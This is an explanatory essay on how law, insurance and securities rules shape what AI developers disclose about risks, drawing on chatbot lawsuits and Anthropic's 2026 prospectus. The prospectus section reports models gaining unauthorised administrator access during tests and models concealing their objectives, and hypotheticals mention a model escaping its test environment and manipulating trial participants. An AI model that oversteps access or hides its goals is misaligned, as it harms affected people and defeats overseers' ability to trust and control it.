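Most lawsuits never reach trial. A company can settle, and it will often pay extra if the victim agrees not to talk. Suppose a chatbot has harmed ten people besides the one suing, and each of the ten has a claim worth $5 million. If the first case stays secret, each has a 10% chance of suing, perhaps because they don't realise that the chatbot was at fault. If the case becomes public, the chance rises to 50%. Publicity would cost the company an extra $20 million on average, so it would pay the first victim up to that much for silence, on top of the value of the claim. That silence would leave the other ten less likely to sue and be compensated.

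In Daughety and Reinganum's model (*Secrecy and Safety*, 2005), products are less safe on average when settlements can be confidential. Later customers don't learn about earlier harm, so the firm has less reason to improve the product.

In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, a start-up whose chatbots play fictional characters, agreed to settle lawsuits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. In the best-known case, Megan Garcia had sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The court then dismissed that case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties did not disclose the terms, according to the newspaper Dawn. The families may have had good reasons to avoid a trial, but the public lost the chance to hear Character.AI's staff testify about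 how they had tested the product for teenagers.

One company's settlement doesn't always end a case. Later that month, Snap and TikTok settled with a woman who said social media companies had designed their platforms to addict young users. Her similar claims against Meta and YouTube were due to go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026). It is also probably harder to buy a government's silence than a family's, because governments need the money less and have more interest in publicity. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026.

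### What the chatbot lawsuits have revealed

The clearest example of a court forcing disclosure is only days old. In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and she had opened another. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing the company for negligence.

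OpenAI asked the court to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT secret. US district judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She found that the company had not given specific, compelling reasons for secrecy and ordered that most of the logs be released on 8 December. The parties may still propose sealing the parts about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, but the province opposed the sealing.

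The magazine *Mother Jones* had already published parts of the conversations in the autumn, and the judge gave this as a reason a blanket seal was inappropriate. The leak to the press therefore helped the plaintiffs get the official record released.

In the lawsuit over Adam Raine's suicide, each side has used the record to dispute the other's account. OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI (2025) said the original complaint had used selective portions of his chats, and that the company had filed the transcripts under seal because they were sensitive. The family then chose to keep only part of them sealed. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that OpenAI had given the chatbot contradictory rules, telling it to keep a conversation about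 self-harm going but not to encourage self-harm.

These lawsuits have revealed less about testing. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which concerns another user, repeats the Raines' allegation that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o. It supports its account with a warning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which the safety researcher Jan Leike had already posted publicly when he left OpenAI in 2024. Plaintiffs write their complaints before discovery begins, so they have to rely on journalists and former employees. If a case settles before trial, the public may never see the evidence produced in discovery.

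More documents may come out soon, because Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group, announced three further lawsuits against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. All of these cases concern people who used a chatbot or were attacked by someone who did, so they are unlikely to produce many documents about, say, what unreleased models can do.

### Europe's penalty for withholding evidence

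In many European countries, a plaintiff has no general right to search through the other side's documents. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for people harmed by a defective product to get such documents. It replaces rules from 1985, explicitly includes software and AI, and covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so the victim has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm.

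The victim must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also make the company present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is millions of lines of logs.

If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. This resembles unraveling, except that a judge rather than a sceptical customer treats silence as bad news. Suppose a test log would raise the victim's chance of winning from 30% to 80%. Without the presumption, the company would rather withhold the log. If the presumption also raises the chance to 80% when the log is withheld, the company gains nothing by withholding it.

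The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the victim may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. That could help a victim suing a developer that has no test log to disclose because it never ran the test. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

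The directive also has a defence that may weaken the incentive to share research. A company can usually escape liability by showing that the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect. If developers publish little about a danger, knowledge of it takes longer to become accessible.

Victims can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to private property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a firm selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries but not for money the agent loses, and that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear any losses its agent causes. The directive would not have helped Hugging Face either, because only individuals can claim and OpenAI's main internal model was probably never on the market.

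The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm caused by someone's fault, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that one of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wants it to cover testing and development as well as products on sale. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was enough. The AI Act requires reports to officials but doesn't give victims compensation or a way to obtain the developer's files for a lawsuit.

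### Harm that nobody can pay for

Liability gives a company much less reason to investigate a danger when the harm would exceed its assets. If an AI system has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected loss is $100 million. A developer that can pay at most $20 billion bears only $20 million of that loss, and the victims bear the other $80 million.

Now suppose that a $30 million testing programme would halve the risk. It would save society $50 million but the developer only $10 million, so the developer wouldn't run it. The judgment-proof problem therefore discourages developers from investigating risks as well as from taking precautions. A company has little financial reason to learn about a disaster that would bankrupt it even if the damage were only moderate.

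Small companies reach this point sooner. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes start-ups that sell AI legal advice and have few assets. Their customers often can't afford a lawyer, so they turn to AI and are unlikely to sue.

### Liability or regulation?

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out four questions for choosing between lawsuits after harm and rules that apply beforehand.

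| Shavell's question | Answer that favours liability | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk, the company or the regulator? | The company | Usually the developer |
| Can the company pay for the harm? | Yes | Yes for most single injuries, no for a catastrophe |
| Would victims actually sue? | Yes | Often not, if harm is diffuse or hard to trace |
| Which system costs less to run? | Lawsuits, since they cost money only after harm | Unclear |

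The first answer supports liability, because a liability rule lets developers use what they know without explaining it to anyone. But this argument would weaken if reporting laws gave regulators good information and so narrowed the gap between what they know and what developers know.

The second and third answers favour regulation for the worst harms. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. They add that nobody has an obvious claim when AI distorts an election, and that a final judgment can take years or even decades.

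The administrative costs of regulation and lawsuits are hard to compare. A regulator has to inspect careful developers as well as careless ones, but only a handful of developers are at the frontier. Lawsuits are expensive when they happen. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), roughly half of US tort payments reach victims, compared with about 85% in a federal compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

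Shavell concluded that society should generally use both liability and regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree, though they would choose regulation if they could have only one.

### Weil's case for paying after near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants to expand developers' liability by applying strict liability, rather than negligence, to frontier AI. He argues that courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases. After a car accident, for example, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Under negligence, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably not have to pay if someone bypassed its safeguards and used the model for a huge fraud, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

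Strict liability would also give developers less reason than negligence does to avoid putting findings in writing. The plaintiff would not have to prove carelessness, so a report showing that the developer knew about the danger would not raise its chance of losing from 20% to 60%. The report could still help the developer avoid the harm.

Some harms would be too large to pay for, so Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses. For example, if an AI system running a drug trial manipulated people into taking part and some of them suffered serious side effects, a court would make the responsible company compensate them and also pay for the risk that a similar system might have caused a catastrophe.

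Charging developers for near misses can cover the damage from a catastrophe only if near misses are common. Suppose a developer can pay $20 billion and a catastrophe would do $5 trillion of damage. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, charging $5 billion for each covers the whole amount. If there are only ten, the charge for each would have to be $500 billion, which is more than the developer can pay. Weil accepts this limit and suggests that governments might then need to approve models before release, as they do with new drugs.

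US courts may not accept either part of the plan. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges hesitate to classify more activities as abnormally dangerous. In 2003, the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If a breach like the one at Hugging Face caused $10 million in damage, a court that followed this guidance would rarely award more than about $90 million in punitive damages.

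Large punitive damages could also bring back the problem that strict liability solves. A court would have to estimate how close an incident came to disaster, and the company's own risk analysis would be the obvious evidence. A developer that expected to pay $5 billion for a near miss would have a strong reason to settle quietly with the victim and avoid analysing what might have happened.

Ball objects to making developers pay for what other people do with their models. Telephone companies don't compensate the victims of telephone fraud, and almost anything people do with intelligence is in some sense foreseeable. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money, even if someone else is more to blame. If a start-up builds a careless product on Anthropic's model, the victim will probably sue Anthropic.

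The telephone comparison is weaker than it looks. A telephone company can't easily stop fraudulent calls without listening to everyone's calls, while AI developers already train their models to refuse some requests and monitor for misuse, so it is reasonable to ask whether they did so competently. Ball's point about blame is stronger, because a developer several steps removed from the harm may have had no way to prevent it.

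In an earlier essay, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball also doubts that liability does much to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme losses. If so, raising the damages won't help much, and a regulator would have to make companies examine these risks.

### Developer or deployer?

When a hospital uses an AI system and a patient is harmed, a court could hold either the hospital or the developer responsible. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models this choice. An expert, such as a surgeon, can take a safe course or a risky one. An AI tool recommends one of them, and the expert can pay to check whether the recommendation rests on a hallucination, meaning false information the tool made up. The developer can spend money to make the tool more accurate, but the expert can't see how much it spends.

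Suppose a type of operation harms 30% of patients, and the tool hallucinates 40% of the time. When it hallucinates, it is still right half the time by luck, so it is right 80% of the time overall. If it recommends the operation, the chance of harm falls to about 10%. The harm would cost the patient $200,000, so expected damages are about $19,400, more than the $10,000 the surgeon would earn. A surgeon who has to pay those damages won't operate on the tool's recommendation alone. If the developer pays instead, a surgeon who isn't worried about reputation will operate without checking.

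Making the surgeon liable therefore encourages checking, but it leaves the developer with no reason to improve the tool. De Chiara and colleagues find that users should be liable only if liability makes them check. If users wouldn't check anyway, or the tool is already so accurate that they don't need to, the developer should be liable. This means the best rule can change as AI improves.

Deployers who monitor the AI systems they run produce information that can be disclosed. Many deployers don't, and a rule that puts all liability on developers might lead even fewer to do so. One compromise is to make the developer pay unless the deployer failed to supervise the system, but a court would then need good records of what the deployer did.

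The dilemma arises partly because users can't see the developer's investment. De Chiara and colleagues cite earlier work by Hay and Spier, who found that making users alone liable works well if users can see how safe a product is and can afford to pay for the harm, because they would then refuse to buy unsafe products. Better disclosure by developers would therefore make it more sensible to hold deployers responsible.

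### Using both, and trading one for the other

Regulation and liability can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is small, but US courts treat a breach of a safety law as strong evidence of negligence. If breaking its own framework raised a developer's chance of losing the $500 million lawsuit from 20% to 60%, the breach would cost it $10 million on average, in addition to any fine. The act also requires large developers to create and keep unredacted model reports, which a plaintiff could ask a court to order released.

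Ball proposes that a government commission license private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could volunteer to be certified and audited annually by one of these bodies, and in return nobody could sue it over other people's misuse of its models. The private body could withdraw this protection if the developer broke the standards. The commission could also revoke a lax body's licence, which would end the protection for every developer that body had certified.

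The immunity doesn't cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. It also doesn't cover a model that escapes from its developer's test environment and harms people, so Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI.

One advantage of the plan is that it would make developers less afraid of their own findings. A certified company could write a frank report about how criminals might misuse its model, and show it to the auditor, without adding $10 million to its expected losses. The exception for deceit would also make hiding the report risky.

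But victims of misuse would lose their best means of obtaining documents. They could sue only by alleging something like recklessness or deceit, which is hard to do without first seeing the company's files. The public would depend on certifiers to notice problems, and certifiers would compete for the developers' business. Ball expects the threat of losing protection to stop developers from choosing a lenient certifier. But the commission might hesitate to withdraw protection, since that would also punish careful developers that used the same certifier. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against this kind of blanket immunity in exchange for meeting a standard.

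A narrower bargain would protect the investigation but still let people sue the company. After a US plane crash, people can sue the airline or the manufacturer, but they can't use the official investigators' report as evidence in a claim for damages. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a workshop whose participants suggested that safe harbours could encourage AI companies to disclose risks early enough for others to act. If the protection covered only the report, plaintiffs could still demand the underlying logs and messages, and a company that ignored the report's warnings could lose in court.

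## Do insurers and investors learn what the public does not?

Insurers can learn more than the public, because they can refuse to cover a company that won't answer their questions. But they keep most of the answers confidential, and after an accident they may help a client hide what went wrong. Investors in listed companies mostly read the same documents as everyone else. Securities law requires companies to publish the risks that could cost investors money, and in October 2026 it led Anthropic to publish about 69,800 words of warnings.

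### Questions with a price attached

An insurer loses money when it covers a careless company, so it has a reason to find out how careful each applicant is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests asking firms that build or use AI agents whether the agent acts or only recommends, how much human oversight it gets, what the pre-release test logs show and how staff report near misses. An applicant that refuses to answer can expect a high price or no cover, and one that lies may have a later claim refused, which gives insurers leverage that ordinary customers lack.

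The riskiest firms are the most eager to buy insurance, a problem called adverse selection. Suppose half of the firms seeking cover expect to lose $20,000 a year to their agents' mistakes, and the other half expect to lose $100,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart must charge at least $60,000 to break even. At that price the careful firms go without, which leaves the insurer with clients who cost it $100,000 each.

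According to the study, applicants often fill in questionnaires wrongly, through misunderstanding or deceit, so even good questions may not separate the two groups. The study therefore recommends that insurers also test the systems. Such tests can find real differences. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models of similar ability, the results varied dramatically, apparently because the models' safeguards differed.

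Even an insurer that gets true answers may not be able to estimate risk from them. It might learn that a person approves every payment an agent makes, but not how much that reduces losses. Insurers would normally learn this from past claims, but there are few for AI agents. An insurer that has seen ten claims in a year can conclude only that the long-run average is probably between about 5 and 18. Waiting for more data may not help much, because the length of task that agents can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, agents could complete tasks 64 times as long after two years, and the early claims would be a poor guide to future losses.

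Insurers have assessed risks with little data before. In the 1970s, those covering US nuclear plants expected about one serious incident every 400 reactor-years. That was roughly right, whereas a government report of the time had estimated one every 20,000. The study attributes the insurers' accuracy partly to their own engineers and plant inspections.

### After the accident

Before selling a policy, an insurer wants to learn any damaging facts about its client. After an accident, it may have to pay the damages its client owes, so it gains if such facts stay hidden. In an earlier example, a written finding cost a developer $10 million on average by making the developer more likely to lose a lawsuit. If the developer is insured, the insurer bears much of that cost. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites evidence that insurers have sometimes helped clients hide damaging information to protect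 them from lawsuits.

The study recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim, and that they pool what they learn in a shared database. It also recommends that governments make companies disclose severe incidents, and that a public body run a voluntary, anonymous database. According to the study, no voluntary scheme is likely to persuade developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputation.

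A single insurer would find it hard to insist on forensic reports, because clients could move to a competitor that didn't require them. The study therefore gives the same advice to reinsurers, which insure the insurers and could impose the condition on many insurers at once. But the reports could still help people sue the client, and the insurer would have to pay if they won.

Anaesthesia is a more hopeful precedent. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, US insurers and anaesthetists began to pool confidential claims and publish safety advice based on them. Doctors who followed the advice paid 15–25% less for insurance. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though other medical advances probably contributed. The public never saw the individual files, but patients still benefited from what the insurers learned.

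AI insurers may not start sharing data soon. In a new market, an insurer with better data than its rivals can choose better clients, so it has a reason not to share. Major cyber insurers formed a data-sharing partnership only in 2021. The study argues that AI changes too fast for private data to stay valuable for long, so insurers would lose less by sharing it. Its lead author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI agents and would gain if the market grew.

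### Leaving AI out of the policy

Many insurers have so far preferred to avoid the risk. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. WR Berkley and other large insurers filed their own exclusions, and US regulators have approved more than 80% of such filings. As of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older policies that did not mention AI.

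A few insurers sell policies written for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. These policies tend to exclude widespread failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of the market for those models, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of clients at once.

The public can learn little from an exclusion about how dangerous a product is. The insurer may have found a serious problem, or it may be unable to set a price. An insurer that won't cover AI also has no reason to ask about it, so exclusions remove a source of information just as companies are starting to rely on AI agents.

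### A government insurer that surveys experts

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that private insurers will offer almost no cover for catastrophes costing more than about $50 billion. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government cover such disasters. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run. Because the developer would pay before any harm occurs, the fee could influence even a company that would be unable to pay damages afterwards.

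The US government already indemnifies nuclear operators, but it based their fees on each plant's maximum power output, so an operator that ran its plant more safely paid no less. Trout wants fees to reflect risk. For example, if a training run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $200 million.

Regulators don't know those odds, so Trout would survey experts, including the developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that prove more common than predicted. Suppose the experts predict that 20% of them will call a danger high, and 35% do. Those who called it high score log(35/20), or about 0.56, and the rest score log(65/80), or about −0.21. People who sincerely hold a view usually expect it to be more common than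 others predict, so they expect to score best by answering honestly, as long as they think most others are honest too.

Developers could still lower their fees by understating the risk. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee and making sure most respondents are independent. The first measure might tempt developers to exaggerate the risk from their rivals. The second gives most of the weight to people who know less about what happens inside the labs.

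The scheme could encourage disclosure if the experts rated each developer separately. In the example, a developer that halved its risk would save $100 million, but only if it convinced the experts that it had. However, Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for efficiency. If all developers using the same amount paid the same fee, a careful one would gain little by proving it was safer. And the public would learn only an estimate of the risk, not the evidence behind it.

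### What investors have to be told

A prospectus is the document that a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. In the United States, it describes the company's business, finances and managers, and the main factors that make the shares a risky investment. It must include facts that are "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider them important. For events that may never happen, courts consider both how likely the event is and how large its effect would be. A 0.1% chance of losing $100 billion could therefore matter as much as a 10% chance of losing $1 billion.

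Buyers can sue if a prospectus leaves out a material fact it should have included. The company is generally liable even if the omission was an honest mistake, but its directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by showing they investigated properly.

This encourages companies to list every risk they can think of. Suppose there is a 1% chance that some danger will reduce the value of the shares sold by $20 billion, and a 30% chance that investors would then win a lawsuit if the prospectus hadn't mentioned it. Leaving it out costs the company $60 million on average, while adding a paragraph takes a few hours of a lawyer's time. Investors are used to long lists of warnings, so one more is unlikely to lower the price. But the reader can't tell which risks worry the company most.

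The law is better at getting companies to disclose incidents that have already happened. In 2021, a US appeals court let investors sue Alphabet over filings that described a privacy failure as only a possibility when the company had already found one. After that ruling, a company that knows of an incident takes a legal risk if it writes only that one "could" occur.

### Anthropic's 69,800 words

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the prospectus's risk section with those of other technology companies. Anthropic's is the longest, at 69,800 words, and would take most people more than four hours to read. The next longest, from the quantum computing company Quantinuum, is 50,400 words, and Meta's is 15,600.

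The length comes partly from matters unrelated to AI safety, such as Anthropic's huge commitments to buy computing power and its dispute with the Pentagon. Much of the text is also routine. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document, calls such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate.

The most striking warning in Anthropic's SEC filing is that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards (quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026)). It is also one of the least informative, because Anthropic gives no probability and doesn't say whether it shares the concern. Mowshowitz complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger.

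Anthropic's staff have been blunter outside the prospectus. A few weeks before the filing, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10%, according to The State of AI. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. An investor would learn more from either figure than from the sentence in the prospectus.

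Other statements are more specific. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic also said that its most capable models had already shown abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons, and that people had got around its safeguards. These claims describe past events, so later evidence could prove them wrong.

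Anthropic also told investors that its models do a growing share of its coding and safety research. It added that some models conceal their objectives or behaviour, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline". This is a prediction, but Anthropic explained the basis for it, so regulators and customers have reason not to assume that the company's safety tests will stay as reliable as they are now.

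Some of the most concrete details in Anthropic's prospectus concern money. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has made uncapped promises to cover others' losses, and that its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic also disclosed that the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, had demanded information from it. Anthropic had already described some of its models' break-ins publicly in July, so the prospectus probably told people more about its finances and legal problems than about its incidents.

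The warnings did not deter investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, and its shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The offer price may have reflected the risks, so this doesn't prove that buyers ignored them. But someone who feared extinction would be no safer holding government bonds, so that fear gives investors little reason to pay less for Anthropic's shares. They can therefore put pressure on the company over lawsuits and lost customers, but hardly at all over the risk of extinction.

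### Whose losses count?

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the prospectus covers harm to society only as a possible cost to Anthropic. Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, keeps a register of 103 AI risks that records who bore the costs. By Chakravorti's account, Anthropic mentions people's overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of skills that can follow.

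Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement". It would explain, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must consider the public as well as its shareholders. Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. Chakravorti says Anthropic's reports so far describe effort rather than results.

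The criticism is fair about the purpose of a prospectus, but some of its examples are poor tests of Anthropic's candour. One of them, a fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people in the Netherlands, predates Anthropic's products. A public statement would need some way to punish omissions. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, but a worker who lost skills by relying on AI could not sue over a misleading public statement unless the law allowed it.

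Defenders of the prospectus can reply that it turns informal remarks into statements the company can be held to. The State of AI points out that Anthropic could discuss existential risk for years with few consequences, whereas its officers and directors have to sign the prospectus. Anthropic seems aware of the difference, because it warns investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

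A warning in the prospectus can help or hurt Anthropic in court, depending on who is suing. Shareholders who lose money after a disaster will find it harder to complain if the prospectus warned them about it. An injured member of the public, however, could use the same warning as evidence that the company knew its safeguards were incomplete. The prospectus may therefore help the public more than its purpose suggests, but only after someone has been hurt.

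### Annual reports

Listed companies must also describe their main risks every year. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examined more than 30,000 US annual reports in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025). The share of companies mentioning AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but many of the statements were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk. Companies most often mentioned legal and competitive risks, which fits the earlier finding by Allmendinger and colleagues that filings hardly ever cover harm to democratic processes.

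Specific statements seem more useful to investors than vague ones. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) found that share prices reacted more strongly to annual reports whose risk sections more often named particular people, places, dates and amounts. A company that expects a specific warning to lower its share price may therefore prefer a vague one.

Legal pressure to disclose is also weaker once the shares are on sale. In 2024, the US Supreme Court ruled that investors can't use the main anti-fraud rule to sue a company for leaving something out unless the omission makes something the company said misleading. Companies have kept cyberattacks from investors, and an AI developer might likewise leave a new danger out of its annual report if that didn't make the rest of the report misleading.

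## What would make companies and their employees report against their own interest?

A company will report its own violation or dangerous finding if reporting is less damaging than the risk of getting caught. Governments can encourage this by reducing the penalty for companies that come forward, but this does little if the report also leads to lawsuits. Employees who speak up risk their careers, and the law protects them only if they report certain kinds of problems to certain people.

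### A discount for owning up

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, work out how much to reduce the penalty for violators who report themselves. Suppose the penalty for breaking a safety rule is $1 million and the authorities catch 10% of violators. A company that breaks the rule and stays silent pays $100,000 on average. If it would pay only $99,000 after reporting itself, reporting saves it $1,000 on average.

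The discount barely affects the decision to break the rule in the first place. A company that would gain $150,000 by breaking it will do so with or without the discount, and one that would gain $50,000 won't. In general, if the full penalty is s, the chance of detection is p and the reduced penalty is r, a violator reports when

r ≤ p × s.

Setting r equal to p × s brings in the reports and leaves deterrence exactly as it was.

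Self-reporting also saves the government money. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies break the rule and investigating a company costs $20,000. Without self-reporting, the authorities investigate 100 companies at random, spend $2 million and find about 20 violations. With self-reporting, all 200 violators come forward, and the authorities investigate a tenth of the other 800 companies, for $1.6 million.

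Regulators can't stop investigating altogether. If the chance of detection fell to 1%, violators would report themselves only if the penalty for doing so were $10,000 or less, and a penalty that small would deter hardly anyone.

The discount is harder to set when violators learn how likely they are to be caught, a case that *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting* examines. Suppose a company learns after breaking the rule that its chance of being caught is some figure between 0 and 20%, with every figure equally likely. At a reduced penalty of $100,000, it reports only if the chance is 10% or more. Violators then pay $75,000 on average instead of $100,000, so the rule deters less. The paper shows that when the chances are evenly spread like this, the best discount gets smaller as they vary more. AI developers offered a discount would then mostly report failures that outsiders were likely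 to discover anyway, such as those on public websites.

### When the lawsuit costs more than the fine

Suppose that reporting also adds $300,000 to the damages the company expects to pay, because victims learn whom to sue and get a document to use in court. Even if the government waives the penalty completely, reporting costs the company $300,000, compared with $100,000 for staying silent. The government therefore has to change something other than the discount it offers for reporting.

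| Situation | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of reporting | Does the company report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra damages, penalty of $99,000 for reporters | $100,000 | $99,000 | Yes |
| $300,000 in extra damages, no penalty for reporters | $100,000 | $300,000 | No |
| Confidentiality cuts the extra damages to $50,000, penalty of $40,000 for reporters | $100,000 | $90,000 | Yes |
| $300,000 in extra damages, full penalty raised to $4 million, no penalty for reporters | $400,000 | $300,000 | Yes |

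Confidentiality encourages reporting partly by keeping information from victims, so some of them never get compensation. A milder protection would keep the report itself out of court, as US law does with official reports on plane crashes, but let victims sue using other evidence.

Immunity from lawsuits would take more from victims, but the government could charge the company for it. If staying silent would cost the company $50,000 in expected damages on top of the $100,000 in expected fines, it would pay a penalty of up to $150,000 for immunity. Deterrence would stay the same, and the government could pass the money on to the victims.

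Reduced penalties have a more basic limitation for AI. A dangerous test result usually breaks no law, so there is no fine to reduce. Even where California's SB 53 imposes a fine, leniency can't be worth more than the $1 million maximum. Marlow, the invented developer, feared a launch delay that would cost $30 million. A regulator could remove that fear by promising never to delay a launch because of a report, but it would then give up one of the main reasons for wanting the report.

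### Why a company might not police itself

A large company often doesn't know what its staff or its AI agents have done unless it checks, and checking can increase its chance of punishment. This problem doesn't arise for the violators in Kaplow and Shavell's model, who know what they have done. Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman explored it in a 1997 article on corporate misconduct.

Suppose a developer's agents break a rule 100 times a year, and the authorities discover 10% of the violations and fine the developer $1 million for each one they discover. The developer expects to pay $10 million. If it starts to monitor its agents, it prevents 20 violations, but its logs and internal reports give the authorities a 15% chance of discovering each of the other 80. It now expects to pay $12 million, so it would be better off not monitoring even if monitoring were free.

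In this example, a discount large enough to make the developer report the violations it finds may still be too small to make it look for them. Once it is monitoring, the developer will report its 80 violations if the penalty is no more than $150,000 each. But at $150,000 each it pays $12 million, which is more than it would expect to pay without monitoring. The penalty has to be below $125,000 per violation before monitoring saves the developer any money, and lower still to cover the cost of the monitoring. Another solution is to fine companies that don't monitor. In the example, a fine of $3 million a year would make monitoring worthwhile even with a penalty of $150,000 per violation, provided the monitoring cost less than $1 million.

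Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico analysed the same difficulty in 2000 for companies that audit their own compliance with environmental law. The law has to give a company a reason both to look for violations and to fix them, but the company may fear that regulators will use its audit as evidence against it.

### Pilots and airlines

Aviation has the best-known system of protected reporting. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots but not TWA's.

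The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports the following year. NASA removes the names before it shares anything. A pilot who reports within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

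NASA has received about 2 million reports, which shows that people will use such a system. The total doesn't show how many accidents the system has prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same period. The reports also can't measure how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many pilots don't report.

Some features of pilots' hazard reporting would be hard to copy for AI. Pilots may die if a hazard goes unfixed, so they have a personal reason to report it. There are also hundreds of thousands of pilots, which makes it easy to hide who sent a report. It would be harder to hide the source of a report from one of the few frontier AI developers.

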